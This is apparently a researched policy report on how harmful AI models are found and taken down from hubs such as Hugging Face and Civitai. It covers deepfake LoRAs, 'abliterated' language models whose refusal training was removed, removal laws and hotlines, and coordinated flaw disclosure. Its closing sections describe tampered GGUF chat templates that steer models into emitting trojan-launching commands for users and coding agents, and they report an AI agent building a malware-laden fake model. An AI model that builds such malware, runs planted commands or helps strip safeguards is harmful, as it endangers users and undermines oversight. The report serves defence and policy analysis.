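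Reporters have good reasons to write about famous victims, besides attracting more readers. They can identify an actress from a file name or a reverse image search, and she may have a spokesperson who can confirm that she never consented. If the victim is a schoolteacher, they may be unable to find out who she is, and naming her could lead more people to the pictures.

But the victims reporters choose to write about affect which remedies people think of. Even if Civitai's 2023 filter on celebrities' names had worked perfectly, it would not have protected a woman whose colleague uploaded her photograph to an image editor.

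English-language reporting also concentrates on a few hubs. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, used 99 search terms to search eight hubs for image models that openly advertised a harmful purpose. They classified the results with GPT-5 and found 23,947 models up to May 2026.

| Hub | Models found |
|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 |
| CivArchive | 8,318 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 |
| Shakker | 1,015 |
| SeaArt | 806 |
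| TensorArt | 781 |
| Hugging Face | 621 |
| ModelScope | 20 |

LiblibAI, a Chinese hub, had nearly three times as many of these models as Hugging Face, though it rarely appears in English-language news. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues counted versions and copies separately, and CivArchive mostly links to files that other sites store. Their search also depended on what uploaders wrote, and many of the copied Civitai models on Hugging Face have no meaningful description, so the count of 621 is probably far too low.

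The total can also mislead readers. A headline about 24,000 harmful models would be accurate by the study's definition, but most readers would imagine something worse. Since laws differ between countries, Wang and colleagues counted a purpose as harmful if any of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it. About 38% of the models infringed intellectual property, for example by copying a cartoon character, and about 76% were for sexual or nude content, much of which is legal in many countries. A model could fall into both groups. Only 935 were for the likeness of a real person, and 1,105 were for sexual content involving minors.

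Wang and colleagues also studied the business around the models, which a reporter who follows one hub would easily miss. They grouped models whose pages shared contact details, payment links or order forms. The largest group had 668 models on three hubs. Nearly all linked to a price list for new models or to a document showing 914 completed commissions. Deleting one of these models would remove one advertisement but leave the order form online.

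### Language models that no longer refuse

Of the nine cases described earlier in which outsiders exposed harmful material on a hub, only one, GPT-4chan, involved a language model. The others involved pictures or tools for making them. When reporters publish a blurred fake nude, readers understand the harm immediately, but there is no comparable picture for a language model that never refuses a request.

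Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo this training in an open model and publish the result. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched for such models on Hugging Face by tracing what each model was made from. If a model's page said it was trained on a dataset of harmful answers, or built from a model without safeguards, their software could infer that it probably lacked safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, instead used search terms and the catalogues of known uploaders, and had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 how many models Hugging Face listed as "abliterated", which means that someone has edited a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse.

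| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Language models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| NPR | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| 10a Labs | Original models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |

The two figures from 10a Labs add up to 11,635, almost the same as the count by Lin and colleagues. This is probably a coincidence, because the two groups used different definitions. Lin and colleagues included Mistral 7B, an ordinary base model that people have downloaded more than 19 million times. 10a Labs' definition excludes it because a base model has not yet been trained to refuse, so there was no refusal training to remove.

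Both counts have weaknesses. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 models and confirmed that all lacked safeguards, which supports their list but doesn't show how many models they missed. 10a Labs didn't have people check GPT-5's decisions. But classification errors can't easily explain such large growth. NPR's figure is up from about 600 in 2024. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original models a month until late 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command, and about 338 a month afterwards.

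### Why a violation is harder to define

A moderator judging a fake nude needs to know whether it shows a real person and whether that person consented. A language model that answers every request doesn't depict anyone who could complain. Hugging Face bans hate speech and terrorist content, but the weights of such a model aren't either until someone prompts it to produce them. Lin and colleagues treat uploading these models as a breach of Hugging Face's policy, which is debatable, and the company openly lists thousands of them.

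The models also have legitimate users. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR the models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, said police may use them to simulate attacks. The models run on people's own computers, so neither the hub nor the developer can see who uses them for these purposes.

Studies of the applications people build with the models don't settle the matter either, because they disagree about how many are malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended the models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 229 projects, and judged only 14 (6%) to be designed for malicious services. The studies covered different periods and used different search methods, but they also counted different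 things as malicious. The 14 projects were all for erotic role-play or stories, while 10a Labs' category included hacking, fraud and malware.

A hub that banned every model that helps with dangerous requests would have to ban ordinary models too. Tech Against Terrorism sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Around a third gave real assistance. The models fulfilled 17% of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% when they claimed to be researchers. Two models with their safeguards removed fulfilled 89% and 100%. The altered models are clearly worse, but only by degree, so a hub would have to choose a cut-off. If it banned only models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, it would delete a security researcher's model and keep a base model that answers the same questions.

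A model can be hard to judge even when its maker has chosen an extremist ideology for it. Lin and colleagues describe a program on GitHub whose maker had further trained a small language model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racist hate, while two ordinary models refused more than 90%. The comparison can't show how much the Nazi texts contributed to this difference, because the small model had no safeguards to begin with. A history teacher could also make such a program for a lesson, so a moderator would have to look at how its maker presented it.

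No study appears to have counted language models tuned for extremism. Among the 23,947 image models Wang and colleagues found, only one fell under hate, harassment or extremism. Such models may be rare, but the search could easily have missed them. It used ten terms for that category, taken from the hubs' rules, and extremists are unlikely to label their models with the words companies use to ban them. *IYKYK* tested eight language models on the coded vocabulary of two extremist communities and found that they understood it much better when the prompt supplied extra context, which a keyword search doesn't have.

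Training data has also received little attention. *Beyond the pale* (2026) searched the training data of language models for extremist documents, but could give only a minimum for how common they are.

The remaining evidence is mostly individual cases. Small Wars Journal (2026) described an early-stage project that was seeking recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina to build a Nazi-themed language model. 404 Media's *Founder of New Nazi Group The Base Instructs Followers to Use Uncensored* reports that the group's leader had recommended that his followers use a model without safeguards. 404 Media had seen no evidence of whether or how they used it. These cases show that extremists are interested in such models, but not how much the models help them.

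### Does a report advertise the tool?

A reporter who exposes an undressing tool also tells people that it exists. Attention can greatly increase use. In late December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of an undressed woman on a SpaceX rocket, made by Grok, his company's chatbot. Li and colleagues cite estimates that users asked Grok for about 311,000 images in the week before the post and 4.4 million in the week after. Musk was promoting the tool to a vast audience who could use it immediately, so a critical article would surely have a smaller effect, but some of its readers may also be curious to try the tool.

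Bouchaud and Semenzin weighed this risk in their report on Hugging Face and decided that "the harm of continued silence outweighs the risk of disclosure", because the platform was popular and people were already finding the tools. Their decoys support this, since they received more than a thousand requests in a week without any advertising. They also gave Hugging Face advance notice so that it could act first.

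Whether publicity helps depends largely on how the hub responds. Take an invented example in which people use a tool 100 times a day and, without press coverage, it would stay online for another 200 days, for a total of 20,000 uses. An article raises use to 150 times a day. If the hub deletes the tool after five days, the total is only 750, but if the hub does nothing, it is 30,000. In this example, publishing reduces expected use only if the chance of removal is above about 34%. Telling the hub privately before publication makes a reduction more likely, because the hub can remove the tool before any reader looks for it.

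The calculation excludes copies, which publicity can also encourage. The developer of the one-command tool for removing safeguards told NPR he was working to keep the tool available in case hubs started deleting the models made with it.

Reporters can reduce the risk by leaving out names and links. Readers need to know which company hosts the tools, what they do and roughly how many there are, but not where to find them. The hub does need the addresses, and Transformer sent its list to Hugging Face privately. Bouchaud and Semenzin withheld less, printing word for word a dozen of the requests they had logged, including two that concerned children. They argued that readers would otherwise not understand how degrading the requests were. That argument is reasonable for one or two examples but weaker for each additional one.

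When reporters withhold details, other people can't check the claim or see whether the hub removed everything. 10a Labs named the accounts that had published the most copies. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of them, so Hugging Face can use the names to see where enforcement would have the largest effect, but anyone else can use them to find the models. Lin and colleagues notified six hosting companies, including Hugging Face, and report encouraging replies from two smaller ones. They plan to publish the list of models they identified, which would let other researchers check their work but would also give the public a catalogue of more than 11,000 models without safeguards.

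Publishing file hashes instead of names can help a hub find exact copies, but it could also lead readers straight to the files, because the volunteers who moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face built an index that anyone can search by hash. A reporter could instead give the full list to the hub and to a second research group or a regulator, who could check the removals without publishing the list.

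## Can legal notices, hotlines and trusted flaggers do the job?

A reporter who privately sends a hub a list of models relies on the company's goodwill. A company that ignores a legal notice risks a penalty, so a notice is supposed to work even when the company is unwilling. The United States, Britain and the European Union now all require online services to act on some reports, and hotlines for child abuse images have passed on reports since the 1990s. But legislators wrote most of these rules for pictures, so a woman can often get a fake nude of herself taken down while the model that made it stays online.

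The table gives the most likely reading of each channel. Courts do not appear to have settled the doubtful cases.

| Channel | Published fake nude | Undressing Space | LoRA of a real adult | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 48-hour rule | Covered | Probably not | Probably not | Only intimate pictures stored in it |
| UK 48-hour rule | Covered | Probably not | Probably not | Only intimate pictures stored in it |
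| EU notices | If illegal | If illegal | If illegal | If illegal |
| Child-abuse hotlines | If it shows a child | If made for CSAM | Not covered | If it contains CSAM |
| EU nudification ban | Not covered | Probably | Unclear | Not covered |

### The American 48-hour rule

US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, whether the pictures are real or fake. It also gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a removal procedure:

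1. The person depicted, or someone she has authorised, sends the platform a written request.
2. She signs it, says where the picture is, gives her contact details, and states that she believes in good faith that the picture is non-consensual.
3. The platform decides whether the request is valid.
4. If it is, the platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
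5. If the platform does nothing, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, which can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

Reporters and researchers can't use this procedure on their own. Even if the act had covered models, the 404 Media reporter who found more than 5,000 copied models on Hugging Face would have needed authorisation from each person depicted.

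In its guidance, the FTC asks platforms to accept requests from people without an account, give each request a tracking number, and tell the requester the decision. It also suggests that platforms share hashes of removed pictures through NCMEC or StopNCII.org, a service for adults, so other sites can block them. Someone who complains to the agency can list up to five pictures per report and needn't list duplicates, according to the FTC's video instructions.

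A model hub probably has to follow the Take It Down Act. The act applies to services that are open to the public and consist mainly of what their users post, "including" messages, videos, images, games and audio files. Models aren't listed, but the word "including" suggests that the list is not complete. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman sent reminders to major technology companies. FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) names 15 of them, including GitHub's owner Microsoft, but not Hugging Face or Civitai.

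The bigger obstacle is that the duty applies only to an "intimate visual depiction". If a LoRA's page includes a nude sample picture of a real woman, she can have the picture removed, but the act doesn't clearly require the hub to remove the LoRA. A lawyer could argue that the LoRA is itself a depiction, because the term's definition goes back to an older statute on child abuse images, which also covers stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That phrase describes an ordinary image file, which always gives the same picture. The argument looks weak for a LoRA, which needs a checkpoint and a prompt and can give a different picture every time. It would be stronger for a model that had memorised a particular intimate photograph and could reproduce it.

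A Space is also out of reach, because it sends the fake nude to the visitor's browser without publishing it. The victim has no web address to report and may never learn that the picture exists. A picture of her in a bikini doesn't meet the definition.

On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that run undressing tools, according to its press release. The only specific violation in the FTC (2026) letter template is the lack of a way to request the removal of pictures. A company could correct that by adding a request form and keep running its undressing tool.

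Even for pictures, the rule works better for a single leaked photograph than for a generator's output. Suppose a man uses a LoRA to make ten new fake nudes of a colleague every day and posts them. None is an identical copy of another, so she has to find and report each one. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, raises this problem but argues that only the person depicted can tell a platform for certain that a picture isn't lawful, consensual pornography.

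The act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they accept or how long they take. The available evidence is about how hard reporting is. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search and found the procedures burdensome and unclear. Most platforms tended to keep reported pictures visible rather than take them down as a precaution. The paper also cites interviews by the British charity Refuge, in which 95% of participants were dissatisfied with platforms' responses. Those interviews date from 2022 or earlier, so they can't show whether the 48-hour rule has helped, and none of the seven platforms is a model hub.

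Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act is US Law* notes that some sites make victims create an account before they can report anything. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many fakes circulate in private groups as disappearing messages, which the victim can't see, or on sites that are unlikely to cooperate.

### The British version

Britain adopted a similar duty in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. According to a UK government policy paper, services must have systems designed to remove a picture as soon as is reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most, after someone sends them an "intimate image content report". Some exceptions depend on the service's judgement.

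The British rule extends to anything "substantially the same" as the reported picture, while the American one mentions only identical copies. A service that searched only for exact file hashes would therefore miss some of what it should remove under British law, such as a cropped copy. But a new picture made with the same LoRA is different from the reported one, and a rule about intimate images doesn't obviously apply to a file of weights.

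Britain's penalties are much heavier than those in the United States. UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026) reports that companies can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue or have their services blocked in Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the rules. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, failing to comply with a formal Ofcom decision about intimate images can lead to personal criminal liability.

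The British government also wants victims to need to report a picture only once. Every participating platform would then delete it and block new uploads. This would save victims a great deal of work, but it would not help with a picture the victim has never seen, because nobody can compute its hash until someone finds it.

It is unclear how much of this is already in operation, because individual duties can begin later than the act. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. No compliance figures appear to be public yet.

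### European notices and trusted flaggers

The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader procedure with no fixed deadline. Anybody can send a notice, including a journalist who has no connection to the person depicted. The notice must:

- explain why the material is illegal
- give its exact web address
- include the sender's name and email address, except for reports of CSAM
- state that the sender believes the notice to be accurate.

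The host then has to decide in a timely, careful and objective way, and tell the sender the result. If it removes the material, it must give the uploader its reasons. If it ignores a valid notice, it can lose its protection from liability, and regulators can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

This procedure can reach models because it applies to any illegal information, not only to pictures. But the sender has to name a law that the model breaks. For a LoRA of a real woman, that could be the EU's data protection law. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician uses personal data without any lawful basis. The same could be true of a LoRA trained on a woman's photographs, particularly if its page advertises sexual use. The argument is harder for a LoRA that shows only clothed portraits. A notice gives a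 host actual knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, and few moderators could settle a data protection question that way.

National regulators can name as trusted flaggers organisations that are good at identifying illegal content, independent of the platforms, and accurate in their work. Platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, but the flaggers cannot overrule those decisions. Small companies, possibly including Civitai, are exempt from this duty.

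A trusted flagger that knew how to compare file hashes could send Hugging Face one notice covering thousands of the copied Civitai models, with the evidence for each, which individual victims can't do. But trusted flagger status doesn't permit anyone to generate illegal pictures as evidence, so a flagger would be as limited as a reporter when testing a model that makes CSAM. It would also need people who understand model files, and a flagger that specialises in hate speech or fraud may have none.

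There is little evidence on whether trusted flaggers do this work. None of the nine public cases described earlier is known to have begun with a trusted flagger's notice. Flaggers must publish a report at least once a year that breaks down their notices by company, type of content and outcome. Researchers could use these reports to count the notices about Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub and the share that led to removal, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

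### Hotlines for child abuse images

Hotline staff can check suspected abuse images, a task that other channels leave to the victim or the platform. Anyone can report a web address to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), anonymously if they wish. An analyst opens it and decides whether the material is illegal under British law. If it is, the charity asks the host to remove it or sends the report to a partner hotline in the host's country. It also adds hashes of the images to lists that companies use to block copies.

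The Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs a similar tipline called Cybertip.ca. It also runs Project Arachnid, software that searches the web for known abuse images and sends removal notices to hosts. The centre can act before a victim complains, and it found the images in NudeNet by checking the dataset.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The charity identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of them in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

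These figures measure what analysts found, not how well the hotline works. They don't include how quickly hosts removed the material or what share of public reports were correct. The number of videos jumped partly because better video models let many more people make realistic ones.

According to the report, the charity's analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum in December 2025. Some could reproduce the faces of known abuse victims, child actors and young athletes, and others were for depicting particular sexual acts. Training a LoRA of one child can take as little as 15 minutes. The charity has also found free LoRAs trained on pictures of a victim it calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties.

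A removal request to that forum would be pointless because its operators want the models there. Hotlines depend on cooperative hosts. Hugging Face and Civitai both ban material that sexualises children, so a verified report to either company would probably be much more effective. But the analysts also have to establish what a model does, and a page with an innocent description gives them little evidence. The charity says it is ready to test models if Britain authorises it to do so. It could then report a model without waiting for somebody to post the model's output.

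Hotlines can help check datasets by supplying hashes and confirming matches, as they did for LAION-5B. But they deal with sexual images of children, so an adult victim of a fake nude has to use the platform's own form, StopNCII.org or the police. Britain's hotline charity also runs Report Remove, where people under 18 can confidentially report sexual pictures of themselves.

### Bans on the tools

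Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI tools intended for making intimate images of people without their consent. Euronews' *L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) reported the start of the ban and questioned whether it would stop all such content. As of 5 December, the ban was three days old and had no enforcement record to judge it by.

In principle, it closes the gap that removal rules leave open, because a regulator can act against a tool without first finding a picture it made. A Space advertised for undressing women looks like an easy case. A general image editor that undresses people on request is harder, because its author can say it has another purpose. Seven of the nine leading models in the AI Forensics audit undressed a person on a plain request, and most people who upload an image editor don't describe it as an undressing tool.

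The ban amends the EU's AI Act, which treats a model as a component and reserves the term "AI system" for something closer to a working product. A Space fits that description, but the uploader of a LoRA has an obvious defence, because the LoRA only works with a checkpoint and a separate program. According to Stan, the AI Forensics report argues that the ban won't address the real problem, because the tools don't need to be apps and are available on Hugging Face. Shultz and colleagues likewise recommend extending the rules to the misuse of open models. The ban will probably work better against commercial apps, which have a company and a bank account, than against files that volunteers copy from one hub to another.

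Britain has made it a crime to create or distribute undressing tools, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The same act has a separate offence for tools that make CSAM. Before it became law, the Internet Watch Foundation described the proposed offence as covering making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator".

This offence fits a LoRA better than any other rule here. It is based on the file's purpose, covers people who keep or share the file as well as those who made it, and applies even if nobody has published a picture. It would presumably cover the 202 models on the dark web forum, if the police could identify someone in Britain who had them. It would not make Stable Diffusion 1.5 illegal merely because some people use it to produce abuse images.

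Other jurisdictions were behind Britain when the charity published its comparison in March 2026. No US federal law explicitly banned such generators, although producing the images could already be a crime. EU legislators were negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed to make CSAM.

These bans give police and regulators grounds to act, but they don't entitle members of the public to have a tool removed within 48 hours. Someone in the EU who finds a banned tool on a hub still has to send an ordinary notice, and the hub has no fixed deadline for answering it.

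### Who has to find the material

A study by Shultz and colleagues, which the German organisation Agora Digital published in October 2026, examines what happens when a system relies on reports from victims. Between 26 and 30 September, the team searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. They used Google's search tools and did not download or store any sexual material. They found results for 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

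| What the search found | Members affected |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual pictures, still online | 8 |
| A page linking an undressing tool to the member's biography or portrait | 22 |
| An active page or request naming the member | 11 |
| Search results for content that was no longer findable | 37 |
| Search results for a website that authorities had seized | 26 |

A member can appear in several rows. The team confirmed live manipulated pictures of eight members, all women, which is about 3% of the women in the parliament. The figure of one in six doesn't mean that one in six had a deepfake online. Some of the 37 may never have had one, since websites also use politicians' names to attract searches. But a search for names would miss unnamed pictures and anything in private groups, so the number of women with deepfakes could be well above eight.

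Shultz and colleagues object that European rules take effect only after the harm is done and leave victims to find the material themselves. They also object that the strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small and often foreign sites. Their results support the objection about timing. Authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, but nearly four months later Google still returned results from it for ten members' names. Even after a site is gone, a woman may have to ask a search engine to remove each remaining result separately.

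The study didn't cover model hubs, but victims have an even harder time there. A member of parliament can search for her own name, and may have staff to do it, but she won't find a LoRA of her called "Test model", and no search will show her that a stranger has put her portrait into a Space. Most of the people whose pictures visitors submitted to the AI Forensics decoys were not recognisable public figures, so they probably have no one searching on their behalf.

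The team proposes remedies that would shift the work away from the victim. Regulators would act on their own initiative, search engines would drop every result from a seized domain, and app stores, payment companies and hosts would have to check whom they serve. For a model hub, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to test popular image tools before anyone complains. This duty would make outside reports less necessary, but it would need careful wording to avoid requiring the general monitoring that EU law forbids.

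### Mistaken and abusive notices

A fast removal rule can also be used against lawful material. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the American act "a weapon of mass censorship" but accepts that non-consensual imagery is a serious harm. Pfefferkorn is more hopeful about what the act could do for victims but shares the worry. The act doesn't penalise false requests or require platforms to let uploaders appeal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

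Platforms have a financial incentive to delete a picture when they are unsure whether a request is valid. Suppose wrongly deleting a picture costs a platform $50 in complaints and lost goodwill. If every wrongly rejected request cost it the full $53,088, deleting would be cheaper whenever the request had more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being valid. The real incentive is weaker because the FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply", and it is unlikely to pursue a company over one honest mistake. But a platform that deletes every reported picture without checking still runs almost no legal risk.

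Pfefferkorn expects queer and trans people and sex workers to suffer most from this, partly because of the views of the FTC's current leadership. She also notes that President Trump has vowed to use the act against unflattering speech about himself. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for victims, has also objected to the lack of safeguards.

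The act has some protection against abuse. The sender must be the person depicted or act with her authority, and must sign the request and leave contact details. The signature and contact details discourage casual pranks, but none of these requirements stops a determined liar. European law offers more protection. The uploader is told the reasons for the decision and, except on small platforms, can complain to the company and then to an outside dispute body. Platforms must suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices, and a careless trusted flagger can lose its status.

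Expert review reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. In December 2008 the IWF put a Wikipedia page on its blocklist because the page showed a 1976 album cover with a naked girl. The way British internet providers applied the block also stopped many people from editing Wikipedia. The charity withdrew the listing within days.

Bans on tools can go wrong on a larger scale. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026) condemns both undressing apps and xAI's chatbot Grok, but argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A law covering every program that could undress someone would cover most open image models.

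If a model hub wrongly removes a LoRA of one person, it inconveniences the uploader and perhaps a few hundred users, but wrongly removing a popular checkpoint could break thousands of other people's projects. A hub could therefore disable downloads of a reported LoRA at once and restore them if the uploader wins an appeal, but review a reported checkpoint before restricting it. Harlan and colleagues want platforms to hide reported pictures before reviewing them, and Pfefferkorn asks whether uploaders can get lawful material restored. A temporary block with a quick appeal would partly address both concerns.

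It is not yet known whether abuse of the American procedure is common. Pfefferkorn has asked platforms to publish how many requests they receive, what share they reject, how long removal takes and how many pictures they later restore. She thought it reasonable to expect the first figures at the end of 2026.

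## Can the software-security model of disclosure do the job?

None of the legal channels makes anyone responsible for following a harmful file from one hub to the next. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated software-security reports that affect several companies. Some AI researchers want to copy that system. Hubs and security companies already have something close to it for malicious code hidden in model files.

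### How companies and researchers handle software flaws

Suppose a researcher finds a bug that lets strangers take over a web server. If she publishes it at once, attackers can use it before anyone has a fix, but if she tells only the maker, the maker may ignore her. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise in which she tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed time. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the coordinator's work as gathering information from finders, sharing it with everyone involved, and telling the public about the flaw and its remedy.

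The bug often gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public number that lets everybody refer to the same flaw. Organisations known as numbering authorities issue these numbers, each for its own range of products, and the non-profit MITRE handles disputes. If several companies use the faulty code, or the maker doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to CERT/CC, which sets its own deadline of 45 days, according to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an independent guide for researchers. The guide also describes repeated first-hand experience of companies ignoring an unknown researcher and then answering CERT/CC within days. Some companies also pay finders a reward, called a bug bounty.

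OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how two security companies, Calif and Wiz, independently found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used to run websites, in the two months to October 2026. PHP's maintainers led work on the fix, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the announcement. Everyone involved wanted the flaw gone, but not everyone involved with a harmful LoRA wants it removed.

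### The 2025 proposal for AI flaws

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT, Ruth Appel of Stanford and 32 co-authors proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They had found that many researchers who discover a flaw in an AI system either don't report it or tell only one of the companies it affects.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes a plan in which researchers would report flaws on a standard form. The form would include the name of the system, the time, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. Because a model may misbehave on one attempt and not on the next, the researcher should also measure how often the bad output appears.

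Researchers would follow rules of conduct that Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) compares to those of well-meaning hackers. They would do no harm to users, safeguard privacy and report responsibly. In return, companies would offer them a safe harbour from lawsuits and account bans.

Longpre and Appel also wanted companies to set up proper disclosure programmes. At the time, many offered only an email address. Researchers would be able to report a flaw anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced and fixed it. Companies would also pay rewards for safety problems, which existing bounties often excluded.

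The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including data providers, developers and model hubs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how tags could direct the reports. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", a government agency to those tagged as cybersecurity problems, and Hugging Face and Civitai to those tagged as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

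People would still disagree about what counts as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a 2024 forerunner of the plan, proposed an independent panel to settle these disputes. Model hubs would need such a panel more than software companies do, because an uploader may insist that a LoRA of an actress is harmless fan art.

### What researchers have built since

The main result so far is a reporting website. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. MITRE's AI incident form had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's forms had seven. None of the 12 systems belonged to a model hub.

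On the new site, someone filing a report answers three yes-or-no questions, fills in at least six fields and chooses who should receive it. Software then converts the report into a format other programs can read, and is meant to send it to every chosen developer, agency and database.

The site opened in July 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that the site could deliver reports to only a few organisations so far. There is no published evidence yet that it has led to more reports or faster fixes.

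Hugging Face is unusually close to the project. Avijit Ghosh, one of the four lead authors, works there, and the company took part in the consultations. But the project's reporting site isn't designed for harmful adapters. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning. If someone filing a report says it involves CSAM, the site blocks the report and refers them to the authorities, so hotlines still have to handle the worst models.

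### Malicious code in model files

Some model formats can store program code along with the weights. The best known is pickle, a format from the programming language Python. If somebody loads a malicious pickle file, the hidden code can run immediately and, for example, steal passwords.

Hugging Face scans uploads for such code with its own tools. According to its *Hub documentation*, it also lets the security company Protect AI scan all public repositories. Hugging Face's servers automatically request results from Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, and any warning appears on the model's page with a link to a fuller report.

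Outside researchers can improve the scanner through huntr, a bug bounty programme that Protect AI runs. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, researchers sent in over 200 reports in roughly six months on ways to attack users through model files. The company built the findings into Guardian, so a single private report can improve the check on every file on the hub.

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories. Most of these models may be harmless, because Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags any code that could run by itself, whatever its purpose. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, Hugging Face usually leaves a flagged model up with a warning and lets people download it at their own risk. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a total for removals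 in 2025 or 2026.

Two cases from November 2026 do show removals. On 24 November the security company JFrog, which also scans models for Hugging Face, reported an account that had uploaded a fake version of Meta's Llama model containing a program for stealing passwords and other credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) adds that an AI agent had built the fake, and that the account returned five hours later under a new name. Its next model had no weights, yet Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day.

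Two days later, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes five malicious models in GGUF, a popular format for running language models at home. The start of a GGUF file specifies where the weights end, and programs ignore anything after that point. An account called Mir2k had attached a trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer, after the weights.

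The trojan did nothing until someone started it, so on 26 November Mir2k changed the models' chat templates, the short scripts that format each conversation before the model processes it. The models then began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. The other three models, from a different account, targeted AI coding agents, which can run commands without waiting for a person.

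The five models were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, after 2,807 downloads. In Düzgün's tests, antivirus programs and pickle scanners missed the files. A copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing language models, so even malware can stay available on a second hub after the first has removed it.

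Hugging Face disabled at least 18 malicious repositories within a week, in each case within about a day of an outsider publishing about them. But in 2025, more than a week after 404 Media's article about thousands of copied LoRAs, Transformer found the models still online.

### Why people agree about malware

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, the AI testing organisation Transluce treats a problem as a security vulnerability if it is "clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable", could soon cause concrete harm, and has a feasible technical fix. But Transluce decides case by case how to disclose most problems with a model's behaviour.

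A hidden trojan easily meets the first two conditions, and a hub can meet the third by disabling the file. The trojan also harms the people who download the model, so the hub's users want it removed. By contrast, a LoRA that generates images of a female colleague gives the downloader what he wants and harms the woman, who may never have visited the site.

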